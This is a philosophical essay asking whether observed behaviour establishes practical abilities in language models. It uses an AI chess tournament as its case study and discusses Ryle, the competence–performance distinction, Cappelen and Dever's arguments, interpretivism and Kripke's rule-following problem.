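# Whether behavioural evidence establishes practical abilities in language models

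## Abilities, dispositions and what it is to know how to play chess

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such programs now write software, sit exams and play board games, and people routinely describe them as able to do these things. Whether that description is correct, and whether observing a model's output could settle the matter, are questions for the philosophy of mind and action as much as for engineering. Chess is a convenient example because its rules are short and exact, and anyone can use them to check whether a move is legal.

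In August 2025 Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, held an exhibition chess tournament between eight language models. One match paired Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with OpenAI's o3. As Pedro Pinhata (2025) reported in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, Kimi K2 played well for the few moves in which it followed opening theory (the stock of well-studied first moves), then failed to make a legal move in the four attempts allowed and forfeited. This happened in all four games, none of which got past move eight. In the notes it wrote before moving, Kimi K2 sometimes had the pieces on the right squares but still chose a move that the piece could not make. In its notes for the second game, it had several pieces on the wrong squares.

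Human beginners do not fail like this, because they learn how the bishop moves long before they learn opening theory, if they ever learn opening theory at all. Kimi K2 may have been able to play chess but kept making mistakes, it may have been able to play only openings, or it may never have been playing chess and only reproduced the beginnings of other people's games. People who hold these different views can agree about every recorded move, which makes their disagreement philosophical. Stronger play does not settle it. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) prints a game in which a model produced Black's last 28 moves, up to checkmate, without being shown a board or a list of legal moves, and one can still ask what those moves establish.

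### How a model comes to print a move

Chess players record games by naming each square with a letter from a to h for its column and a number from 1 to 8 for its row, counting from White's side. In standard algebraic notation, Nf3 means that a knight moves to f3, e4 means that a pawn moves to e4, and exd6 means that a pawn from the e-column captures on d6. O-O-O means castling on the queen's side, where the king and rook move together. Some test programs use a plainer form that gives the starting square and then the destination, so Nf3 becomes g1f3. Forsyth-Edwards Notation records a whole position on one line of text. The line for the end of the Fugu game begins 6k1, which means that the top row has six empty squares, then Black's king, then one more empty square.

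The model plays the game through a harness, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define as the code that wraps around a model and controls how it is called. *Game Arena* (2026) describes the one that Kaggle's project uses for chess. On every turn, the harness sends the model the current position and the moves so far, but not a list of the legal moves, and asks for a single move in standard notation. If the reply is illegal, the harness reports only that the move is invalid and asks again. The model loses the game on the fourth failure.

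The model receives all this as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the vocabulary, the network computes the probability that it comes next given everything before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Software picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A move such as Nf3 may take two or three rounds. Only the harness checks the result against the rules of chess, and it does so after the loop has finished.

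The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, engineers adjust the network's numerical weights until it predicts a vast body of text well, and that text includes chess. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI paper saying that GPT-4's pretraining data contained recorded games, but only by players rated 1800 or higher. In post-training, engineers adjust the weights further, using examples of good answers and people's rankings of answers. Many recent models also produce reasoning text before the answer, in which they may list the pieces and compare candidate moves. This text also consists of tokens, and the probabilities for the final move depend on it.

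An account like this explains how the characters get onto the screen, but leaves open whether producing them in this way can amount to playing chess. Some people infer from it that a language model merely predicts tokens and therefore cannot really play. Millière and Buckner (2026) seem right to call this the redescription fallacy in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. People who reason this way mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does, and they also ignore post-training, which optimises for other things.

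The figure of 1800 is an Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. The scale has meaning only through differences. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A player's expected score is 0.5 against an opponent with an equal rating, about 0.76 with a lead of 200 points, and about 0.91 with a lead of 400. After each game, the player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected scores. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) estimated ratings for some language models by playing them against a chess engine at set levels of skill. A rating summarises only results, so where a forfeit counts as a loss, a mediocre player who never breaks a rule can have the same rating as a strong player who occasionally does.

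### Abilities, tendencies and lucky hits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) begins with the broad notion of a power, meaning any possibility that lies in a thing or a person, such as the fragility of a glass. It treats an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action, as the ability to speak French relates a person to speaking French. A practical ability is then a power to do something well or correctly, such as play chess, and an agent has it even when not using it.

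Philosophers disagree about whether a language model is an agent. If we strictly limited abilities to agents, the answer to whether a model can play chess would depend on that dispute, whatever its games showed. It is better to let "ability" apply to any system that might turn out to play, and to argue about agency separately.

A behavioural disposition is a tendency to produce a certain output in certain circumstances. McShane (2025), in *LLM chess*, noticed that almost every game in the Kaggle tournament began 1 e4 c5, the Sicilian Defence, presumably because humans write about it so much. Given a text that starts with 1 e4, these models tended to print c5. This disposition alone does not show whether they were able to play the Sicilian.

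We ascribe know-how when we say that someone knows how to do something. *Knowing How* (Cath 2019) gives dancing the tango and riding a bike as examples. Gilbert Ryle, whose 1949 work set the terms of the debate, took know-how to be a kind of ability. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold instead that it is knowledge of a fact, namely that some way is a way for one to do the thing. The difference matters in the case of a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but can still teach. Many people would say that she still knows how to ski. Defenders of the link with ability reply that she also keeps the ability, in the sense that she would succeed in suitable circumstances, even if her own circumstances will never be suitable again.

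Ability, disposition and success on a given occasion often occur together, so it helps to look at cases where they do not. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet cannot serve just now. In the encyclopedia's terms, she still has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which requires that everything needed be in place. Similarly, if a model has the general ability to play chess, it has that ability even when nobody is running it and no game is in progress.

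A man who sneezes whenever he steps into bright sunlight does so more dependably than most tennis players land a first serve. His sneezing is not an ability, because it happens to him and there is nothing in it for him to get right. Vetter makes the same point in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* with the tendencies to get angry when provoked and to let an implicit bias affect one's judgement. According to Mayr and Vetter in *Adaptive abilities*, these tendencies, unlike abilities, do not put the agent in control.

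A single success is even weaker evidence of an ability than a regular tendency. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in the thin sense that people are able to do whatever they actually do, but she had no control over the result. Similarly, a chess program that picks legal moves at random will sometimes find the best move and occasionally give checkmate.

Kimi K2's opening moves were regular and good, and they were not obviously involuntary or random. Its play got worse once the game went beyond established opening theory, which raises the question of how much control it had over the earlier moves.

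### What counts as the data

At move nine of the tournament's final, o3 had the white pieces and printed the characters O-O-O. The king in the stored position then went from e1 to c1 and the rook from a1 to d1. A commentator would say that o3 castled, or that it brought its king to safety. The first two sentences use observational terms, which describe behaviour without presupposing the ability in question, and they would be true even if o3 had printed the characters by chance. Saying that o3 brought its king to safety credits it with a purpose and some grasp of what threatens a king.

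Errors make the difference easier to see. Suppose a model playing Black requests b6c5, with White's bishop on b6 and a white pawn on c5. One could say that the model mistook White's bishop for its own. One could also say that it tried to capture with a pawn that was not there, since black pawns capture one step diagonally forward. The first description attributes a mistake about whose piece was on b6, and the second a mistake about what kind of piece it was. The game record would contain only the position and the four characters of the requested move, and would fit both descriptions.

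The choice of description matters because some descriptions of behaviour already assume much of the ability they are used to establish. If the evidence includes the statement that Kimi K2 "defended its pawn", the premise contains most of the conclusion that it has the ability. Negative descriptions can do the same. Pinhata writes that Kimi K2 sometimes "forgot how pieces moved", which implies that it once knew how they moved.

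But a description of the data can also leave out too much. If the outputs were listed only as character strings, with no chess vocabulary, nobody could see that the play was good for six moves and then broke down, which is the pattern that needs explaining. A sensible compromise is to use chess concepts to classify the outputs but not to describe the model. A rule-checking program accepts or rejects each string, and a chess engine grades the accepted ones. Saying that the checker accepted a string applies the rules of chess to the string, whereas saying that the model played a legal move usually also suggests that it was choosing among the moves the rules allow.

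### What an ability is and what shows it

The data leave open two questions that writers on language models often conflate. The constitutive question is what having an ability consists in, and the evidential question is what gives good reason to think that a system has one. For example, doctors recognised diabetes by the sweetness of a patient's urine long before anyone had heard of insulin. The sweetness was good evidence of the disease, but it was not what the disease consisted in.

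An answer to the constitutive question does not fix an answer to the evidential one. All four combinations are coherent, and it is not hard to imagine someone who holds each:

| | Observed play can be good enough evidence | Observed play alone is not good enough |
|---|---|---|
| **The ability consists in dispositions to behave** | "To know how to play is to be disposed to play properly, and forty games are a fair sample." | "To know how to play is to be disposed to play properly in any position, and these games covered only familiar ones." |
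| **The ability consists in something further, such as an inner process** | "Playing takes an inner record of the board, and nothing without one could get through 28 moves blindfold." | "A giant table of stored replies could print the same moves, so we have to look inside." |

The worry about familiar positions is practical. The essay *LLMs aren't world models* (2025) describes a man who played a few moves against a newly released model and judged it to be at least his equal. The essay's author, a weaker player than the man, then deliberately played bad moves against the model. He reasoned that it would have been trained on good moves a million times, in opening books, and on bad ones hardly ever. This worry is compatible with the view that chess ability consists entirely in how a system would behave.

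Neglecting the distinction between an ability and the evidence for it leads to two bad inferences. Some people infer that there can be nothing more to the ability to play chess than moves, because moves are our only evidence. Others infer that games provide no evidence of the ability, because it lies in an inner process. Both arguments need a further premise, which their proponents should state.

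### Competence and performance

Kimi K2's defenders can reply that it was able to play chess but something interfered when it made the illegal moves. The standard way to express this in cognitive science is with the distinction Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what someone produces on a particular occasion under particular conditions. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" makes a performance error, because they know how to conjugate "swim", whereas an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin lacks the competence.

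Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that anyone who compares people with machines needs the same distinction, and that researchers had neglected it. His clearest example of failure despite competence is that infants expect unsupported objects to fall, but their clumsiness hides this expectation. They drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, which might suggest that they lack it. But when psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which an object floated in mid-air, the infants stared at it for measurably longer than at an object resting on a surface.

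Success without competence is at least as common in machine learning. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that classified photographs of skin cancers correctly. Researchers found that it relied heavily on whether the picture contained a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. It would therefore be a poor guide for a patient whose growth was photographed without a ruler.

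Because errors of both kinds occur, Millière and Buckner treat performance as "at best defeasible evidence" of competence, meaning evidence that further facts can overturn. This claim is about the evidential question, and people with very different theories of ability can accept it. Firestone's definition of competence is less neutral, because he identifies competence with the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, which leans towards one answer to the constitutive question. A philosopher who takes abilities to be dispositions can still distinguish competence from performance by reading competence as what the system would do if the obstacles were removed.

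"Something got in the way" could be used to excuse any failure. Firestone's discussion of the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky suggests a remedy. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, but this may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised Nim with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because he failed even with the suspected obstacle removed, it became much more reasonable to attribute the failure to a lack of competence.

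One could test Kimi K2 in the same way, for example by asking for moves in another notation or by showing the board as a diagram instead of a line of code. If the illegal moves stopped, the input format would be a likely cause. Giving the model a list of legal moves would also prevent most illegal ones, but a chess player has to be able to tell legal moves from illegal ones, and a model that succeeded only with the list would not have done this itself.

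## The view that what a system does is enough

Tests like these measure only what Kimi K2 does. Some philosophers think that is enough, because what a system does across a wide enough range of circumstances either constitutes its abilities or is very good evidence of them. The classic text is *The Concept of Mind* (1949), in which Ryle argues against the idea that hidden mental episodes make behaviour intelligent.

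### Ryle's regress and his chess learner

Ryle argues against what he calls the intellectualist legend, the doctrine that people act intelligently only when they first consider a suitable rule or maxim and then carry it out. If the legend were true, a chess player would have to go over the relevant rules and tactical advice in his head, however quickly, before making a skilful move.

But considering a maxim is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly. A player who recalled a soup recipe before moving his knight would be considering a maxim, but not one that helped him move intelligently. For that he must pick a pertinent maxim. According to the legend, to pick intelligently he must first consider how to pick, which he can also do well or badly, and so on without end, so he never moves. Even if he somehow settled on "develop your knights early", the maxim would not tell him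 which knight to move now, or where to, and if applying it well meant first consulting another maxim, a new regress would begin. Ryle concludes that people must be able to do some things intelligently without any prior consultation. Once we admit that, we have no reason to demand consultation before a knight move.

The regress argument works against the legend, but not against every view that takes know-how to be knowledge of facts. A defender of such a view can reply that people often act on what they know without consulting it first. The argument also does not show that a player's inner workings have no bearing on whether he can play.

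Ryle illustrates his positive account with a boy learning chess. Before the boy has heard of any rules, he might accidentally make a permitted move with a knight, and a spectator could not tell from the move that it was random. Later he learns the rules by heart and recites them during his first few games. Soon he follows them without thinking of them, and he may even forget how to state them. Another boy might learn the game without hearing any rules, by noticing which moves people accept or reject. Ryle holds that a boy who cannot cite the rules still knows how to play if he "normally does make the permitted moves, avoid the forbidden moves and protest" when his opponent makes a forbidden one, whereas being able only to recite the rules accurately is not knowing how to play.

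Ryle's "normally" allows some slips, though he does not say how many. The boy must also object to other people's illegal moves. The Kaggle tournament could not test this, because the harness stops an illegal move before the opponent sees it. Kimi K2 does badly on the rest of Ryle's standard, since it lost every game by failing to find a legal move in four attempts. So someone who thinks behaviour is enough can still conclude that a language model lacks an ability.

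### Why one good move proves so little

Getting things right is not sufficient for know-how either. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but Ryle reserves the word "intelligent" for the people responsible for their performances. A skilled person meets standards and also applies them, being ready to correct his lapses, repeat his successes and learn from others' examples.

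Ryle argues that this readiness is a disposition and not another hidden episode, though it can look like one. Spectators at a circus admire a clown's skill at tumbling, which a camera could not record separately from the tumbles. The same is true of a glass's brittleness and its breaking, yet nobody infers that brittleness is a secret event inside the glass.

Brittleness is a simple case because it shows itself in more or less one way, whereas know-how shows itself in indefinitely many. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch can tie one, correct a pupil's fumbling, imagine tying it, and work out from a bad knot what went wrong. A chess player uses the same know-how to make good moves and, as a spectator, to see that someone else's move was stupid.

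This variety explains how behaviour could be enough even though no single piece of behaviour ever is. Ryle imagines a drunkard at the chessboard who makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules or have no connection with the position, if he would not repeat the move in the same situation or applaud it when another player made it, and if he could not describe the threat to his king. None of these tests requires looking inside the drunkard. Ryle thinks that for a skill such as marksmanship "a modest assemblage of heterogeneous performances" will usually settle the matter beyond reasonable doubt. One could still ask how any number of moves could show that a player follows the rules of chess rather than other rules that agree with them so far, but Ryle takes the rules of the game for granted.

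Ryle also distinguishes skills from habits. In a habit each performance copies the last, whereas a skilled agent's performance changes in the light of earlier ones. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but its performance can still change in response to earlier material. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that models often do better once the prompt includes a few worked examples. The improvement disappears when the conversation ends, but people also forget things they have learned.

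The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* notes that readers commonly take Ryle to have put forward philosophical behaviourism. The label is misleading if it suggests that he wanted to describe behaviour as bare movement, because his descriptions of what people do include skill, care and carelessness from the start. For example, he would call a wit's remark a joke, but not the same words squawked by a parrot.

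### From one answer to a whole mind

*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) starts with equally rich descriptions of ChatGPT and concludes that it is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Cappelen and Dever call this the Whole Hog Thesis.

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If you ask it for the capital of France, it tells you that it is Paris.
2. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean and how they combine.
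3. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about that topic, and anything that knows things believes them.
4. Answering a question is an action. Anything that acts has intentions, and anything that has intentions has goals.
5. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit the questions, can reason.
6. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, and it can reason.

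Step 1 is the observation, and steps 2 to 5 are links between mental states. Cappelen and Dever treat each link as a reasonable inference that further evidence could overturn, rather than a necessary connection. Someone might grant that Claude answered a question about Spain but refuse to say that it knows anything about Spain. They reply that we rely on this same inference when we set exams, and that without it we would have trouble finding out what anybody knows.

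Cappelen and Dever's argument therefore addresses the evidential question and leaves the constitutive one open, whereas Ryle's account addresses both. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we have strong evidence that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be standing there. Cappelen and Dever can likewise admit that a machine might converse perfectly by looking up every reply in a giant table and have no mind, and still treat conversation as strong evidence of a mind. A critic would have to find the feature that such a machine lacks and show that language models lack it too.

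The step from answering to intending is probably the easiest to challenge. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), chatbots may well lack the intentions that ordinarily lie behind speech. Developers train them with a reward model, a program that scores possible replies, and its scores track the combined preferences of hired raters rather than the attitudes of the user. This is a reason for caution but hardly a refutation, because a training signal that is not itself an intention can still produce a system that has intentions.

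### What may count as an observation

The argument depends mostly on step 1. Saying that ChatGPT answered a question claims more than that it printed the word "Paris", and a critic who doubts that it understands anything will reject the stronger claim. Cappelen and Dever keep the stronger claim. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. If we first needed a theory of understanding, or agreement among linguists on the grammar of Mandarin, we would never find out. Biologists likewise found frogs to study long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog.

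Defenders of this view add that historians, economists and people in daily life ordinarily use descriptions of belief and purpose as data. They argue that a critic who wants to exclude such descriptions only for language models must give a special reason for doing so.

Cappelen and Dever fairly state the objection that their starting point begs the question. No court would accept "Jones murdered Smith with malice aforethought" as evidence that Jones is guilty of murder. Similarly, someone trying to persuade sceptics that the Loch Ness monster exists can cite reports of sightings, but not the sightings themselves. Cappelen and Dever reply that no starting point persuades everyone, and that nearly all users share the reaction that the argument starts from, including some who suppress it for the sake of a theory.

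Pointing out that the reaction is common does not answer the sceptic, who never doubted it. But Cappelen and Dever could make a better argument, which treats people's judgements like reported sightings. It holds that people are excellent at detecting minds, and that a great many people have talked to language models and judged that the models say and believe things, so we have strong evidence that they do. The sceptic can accept that people make these judgements, so the argument does not beg the question, but it does depend on how good people are at detecting minds.

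Cappelen and Dever would put the reliability of our judgements about what has a mind well above 99 per cent, because hardly anyone thinks that a refrigerator has a mind or that a neighbour lacks one. But these are easy cases. Until recently only people could hold a fluent conversation, so a detector that responded only to fluency would have done just as well. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry, that we might be detecting people rather than minds, and reply that audiences readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. This shows that our judgements do not depend on a human shape, but not that they are accurate without one, since the writer decides whether a fictional creature thinks.

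ELIZA, an early chatbot that produced canned replies, is a more useful test. Cappelen and Dever say that it fooled few people for long. They mention a vice-president who took it for a person but was objecting by ELIZA's fourth sentence that the exchange was ridiculous. But he then asked to talk in person, which suggests that he still believed somebody was there.

Rival descriptions also account for the usefulness of the replies. A photocopier can give you a copy of the answer to your question without answering it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new text from a model could inherit its meaning from human writing in this way. They think the idea faces a separate difficulty, however, when a model uses a new name for a new thing.

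The same weakness is easier to see in chess. The man who played a few moves against a new model and judged it to be at least his equal was relying on a way of judging opponents that had presumably served him well against people. People who play sound openings also tend to know the rules. Kimi K2 played sound openings but did not reliably show a grasp of the rules, so an experienced player's impression of its first six moves is weaker evidence of ability than the same impression of a human opponent. It is still some evidence, and further play can confirm or correct it.

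### Failure and the eight-year-old

Critics of language models usually argue from examples of the models' failures. Cappelen and Dever accuse many of them of the Performance–Existence Fallacy, which they define as the mistaken belief that poor performance is evidence that a system lacks linguistic or cognitive capacities. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and walk off in the middle of a conversation, and nobody doubts that they have minds. Aliens with perfect recall would judge us unfairly if they concluded that we have no minds because we cannot remember what happened 742 days ago.

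The definition is too broad, because failure may be poor evidence against having a mind but good evidence against having a particular ability. A child who makes things up still has a mind, but if a child moves the knight like a bishop, game after game, we have good reason to think that she has not learned chess. Cappelen and Dever's detailed replies are more careful than the definition and address several ways in which failure might matter.

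One complaint is that models fail too often. In a study that Cappelen and Dever discuss, Valmeekam and colleagues asked models to plan how to rearrange a few coloured blocks. An early ChatGPT model produced workable plans 1 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for people. In another study, GPT-4 correctly answered 79 per cent of questions such as who Tom Cruise's mother is, but only 33 per cent of questions such as who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, which reverse the first kind. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also recall facts better in one direction than the other. They propose that if a model does no worse than an eight-year-old, its failures cannot show that it lacks something we credit to eight-year-olds. They add that we can change anybody's failure rate by choosing different tasks, so the critic must explain why these tasks matter. Figures from old models also go out of date.

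Another objection is that some errors look more like babble than mistaken answers. Cappelen and Dever asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It replied that Dave Yeates had walked across the exposed seabed in 1975 in about five hours and two minutes. When they then asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it said no and explained why. But people also give irrelevant replies. A pupil asked for the capital of Missouri might announce that he flew in a helicopter yesterday. Such replies stop seeming alarming once we understand what caused them. Here the question assumed that somebody had made the crossing, so no straight answer could be right, and a system strongly disposed to follow instructions might invent one.

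Cappelen and Dever treat fragile reasoning in a similar way. In an old puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. When Cappelen and Dever made the boat big enough for everything, ChatGPT still gave the long solution to the original puzzle. When they told it to read carefully and not to assume that it knew the puzzle, it put everything in the boat. They compare ChatGPT to a student who answers the question he was expecting. They suggest that poor memory explains the failures with blocks, since a planner who loses track of the blocks will plan badly.

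Of the last two explanations, only the careless-reader one has been tested. Cappelen and Dever changed the instructions, and the error went away. The memory explanation remains a conjecture until somebody gives the model a reliable record of where the blocks are and checks whether its plans improve. A similar explanation would not cover all of Kimi K2's failures, because the model sometimes chose an impossible move even when its notes had the pieces on the right squares.

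The complaint about bizarre errors is harder to answer. Someone who adds 3477 and 2508 and gets 5975 can probably add, but someone who says that 1 and 1 make 3 may not be able to, because the task is too simple to leave room for a slip. Models seem to make mistakes of the second kind. Cappelen and Dever point to the hollow mask illusion, in which people see the inside of a mask as a face that bulges outwards. We do not conclude that they cannot see, because human vision developed among objects that mostly bulge outwards and the mask is an abnormal case. Perhaps training gives a model its own normal conditions, and tasks that are easy and normal for us are abnormal for it.

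### Making the best sense of behaviour

In all these replies, Cappelen and Dever look for the description of a model that makes the best sense of its successes and errors together. Interpretivists go further and hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and attributing those beliefs and desires to it is the best way to explain that behaviour. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best-known defenders of this view. Dennett, who admired Ryle, suggests in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* that some version of Ryle's approach may be the step we need to solve the mysteries of the mind. Interpretivism extends naturally to practical abilities, so a system can play chess if crediting it with that ability makes the best sense of what it does.

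A familiar objection is that thermometers would have beliefs, since we could explain a thermometer's reading by saying that it believes the room is warm. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) borrows a distinction from the philosopher William Child between pure and supplemented interpretivism. Pure interpretivism holds that being interpretable in this way is sufficient for having beliefs, whereas supplemented interpretivism also requires certain background conditions. These conditions exclude thermometers, but they also weaken the claim that behaviour is enough, especially if one of them concerns what goes on inside the system.

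Goldstein and Levinstein asked whether language models pass the interpretivist's test. They start from existing theories of belief and desire and check whether models meet the conditions, which is the reverse of Cappelen and Dever's method. An interpretivist attributes beliefs and desires together. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. A model therefore passes the test if its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals.

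Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that a system which only produces text cannot do enough to have goals. They reply that some models now control robotic limbs, and that a human who could act only through text would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. GPT-3 tended to offer more as the proposer if it had already played as the responder. GPT-4's offers did not change in this way, but it tended to ask for less as the responder if it had already been the proposer. This behaviour suggests some grasp of the other player's position. Goldstein and Levinstein are also struck by newer agents that use code editors and web browsers to carry out long tasks.

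Nevertheless, they conclude that the data on dispositions to act are "not decisive". This conclusion is significant because the two philosophers reject the usual sceptical arguments and think the evidence that models represent the world is quite strong. It also shows that an interpretivist cannot settle the question from a few impressive exchanges. If small changes of wording make a model pursue incompatible goals, no single set of goals will make sense of what it does.

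### What would count against an ability

Being able to explain away failures helps defenders of this view, but it also creates their hardest problem. They can take good play as showing that a model has the ability, and blame bad play on carelessness, a memory failure or abnormal conditions. The appeal to normal conditions is especially easy to abuse. For example, someone could call Kimi K2's chess flawless under normal conditions by counting only book openings as normal, even though being able to play chess mostly means coping with unfamiliar positions. If no failure could ever count against an ability, success would tell us very little, because we would credit the model with the ability anyway.

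Cappelen and Dever accept that some failures count against having an ability. A runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes is not of Olympic standard, whatever his excuses. Their most helpful example is a safecracker who fails to open a safe during a robbery. We might discover that he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones. We would then credit him with the weaker ability, which is still useful for choosing which banks to rob. Or we might find no pattern, only accidents such as a slipped drill or a tumbler he could not hear. We could say that he merely has the ability to go through the motions of safecracking, but that would not help us plan a robbery. It may be better to keep calling him a safecracker who sometimes fails.

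The best reply to the problem seems to be that failure counts against an ability when a weaker ability better predicts both the successes and the failures. The critic has to state the weaker ability in general terms, because a list of the tasks the model passed predicts nothing new. The defender's excuses have to meet the same standard, so if removing a supposed obstacle does not make the errors rarer, the defender has to give up that excuse.

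For Kimi K2, the weaker ability might be the ability to continue well-known openings. One could test this by answering the model's first move with a legal move that hardly anyone plays. If Kimi K2 starts choosing illegal moves almost at once, in a simple position with nearly all the pieces at home, that is what we would expect if it had only the weaker ability rather than the ability to play chess. If it copes with strange openings and chooses illegal moves only in long, complicated games, it looks more like a chess player with a limitation. Ryle would also want evidence from other kinds of performance, such as whether it objects when its opponent moves a rook diagonally.

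Finding that a performance relies on a weaker ability does not always rule out a stronger one. Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by stamping his hoof, until investigators found that he was responding to changes in his trainer's posture. Cappelen and Dever compare Hans with an imagined mathematician who proves theorems by watching his colleagues' faces as he writes and adjusting each line to their reactions. If the mathematician can prove new lemmas this way and use them in further proofs, they think he is doing mathematics by an odd method. Hans was not doing arithmetic, because he could respond to only a few cues and could not go on to anything else, and they say much the same about ELIZA. They admit that there is no general method for deciding such cases, so people who agree on every prediction about what a system will do may still disagree about whether its trick counts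 as a skill.

The reply also conflicts with Cappelen and Dever's definition of the Performance–Existence Fallacy, which denies that poor performance is ever evidence that a capacity is missing. If a pattern of failures can favour a weaker ability over a stronger one, poor performance is sometimes such evidence. They would do better to reserve the name for the narrower mistake of concluding that a capacity is missing because of failures that a creature with the capacity would be just as likely to make.

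## The view that behaviour cannot fix which rules are being followed

A model might play sound chess for 59 moves and then, in game after game, start moving its bishops through pawns. We could say that it plays chess but loses track of the pawns late in the game, or that it perfectly plays a slightly different game, in which bishops may pass through pawns from move 60. The two descriptions predict the same moves but differ on which moves are failures, so we cannot choose between them by asking which ability better predicts the model's successes and failures.

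Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument that behaviour cannot settle which rule someone is following. Kripke drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings and did not fully endorse it. His main example comes from arithmetic.

### Plus and quus

Everyone has added only finitely many pairs of numbers. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone now asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that you should have answered 5 if you wanted to go on using "+" as you always have, because you have always used it for a function called quus:

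x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits this hypothesis. The sceptic admits that it is wild and no doubt false, but asks which fact about you makes it false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic assumes that you remember your past perfectly and calculate without mistakes, and lets you cite any fact about your behaviour or mind. The challenge is therefore about what makes it true that you mean plus, and better evidence would not answer it.

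Dispositionalists reply that you mean plus by "+" if you are disposed to answer such questions with the sum, as you would have answered 125 if anyone had asked you for 68 + 57 earlier. But your dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. The sceptic can define a function that agrees with addition for all the numbers you could ever handle and gives 5 for the rest, and your dispositions fit this function as well as they fit addition.

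People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she is adding badly. But if she means whatever function her answers fit, she means a function like addition without the carrying, and 28 is correct. Dispositionalists therefore seem unable to distinguish doing one thing badly from doing another thing well. Kripke thought that nearly all the objections to dispositionalism came down to this problem, because facts about what you will answer do not determine what you should answer.

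Saying that you learned a rule does not answer the sceptic. You may have learned to add by combining two heaps of marbles and counting them all. The sceptic will then ask what makes it true that by "count" you meant counting, and not a different procedure that gives the same result for small heaps.

### Chess and quess

The same argument works for chess. Let quess be a game with the same board, pieces and starting position as chess, and the same rules for the first 59 moves. From move 60, a bishop may pass through any pawns on its diagonal, but not other pieces, and it captures as usual.

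Suppose it is move 60 and White has a bishop on g2 and a pawn on f3, with e4 and d5 empty. The move g2d5 is illegal in chess, because the pawn is in the way, but legal in quess. The games also differ on when a king is in check, because a bishop that can move through a pawn can give check through one.

| From move 60 onwards | Chess | Quess |
|---|---|---|
| A player moves a bishop through a pawn | Illegal | Legal |
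| A player leaves the king facing an enemy bishop, with only a pawn between them | Legal | Illegal, because the king is in check |
| A player objects when the opponent moves a bishop through a pawn | Rightly | Wrongly |

If a model has played forty games without an illegal move, and all of them ended before move 60, its record fits chess and quess equally well, because every move it made is legal in both. Longer games might help less than expected. The rules of chess mostly permit moves and seldom require them, so a model that reaches move 60 and happens not to send a bishop through a pawn has not shown that it treats the move as forbidden. We would learn more from whether it objects when an opponent makes that move, which is one of the things Ryle expected of a boy who knows how to play. If the model passes all these tests, the sceptic can replace 60 with a number larger than the length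 of any game it has played.

Appealing to the model's dispositions, rather than its past behaviour, works better for chess than for arithmetic. There are infinitely many sums but only finitely many chess positions, and each position fits on one line of text. For each line, there is a fact about how likely the model is to print each possible reply, even if nobody ever runs it on that line. The model's dispositions could therefore cover the whole game. Their finite range would be a problem again if we asked which rule the model follows for bishop moves on boards of any size, since some boards are too big for any model to read.

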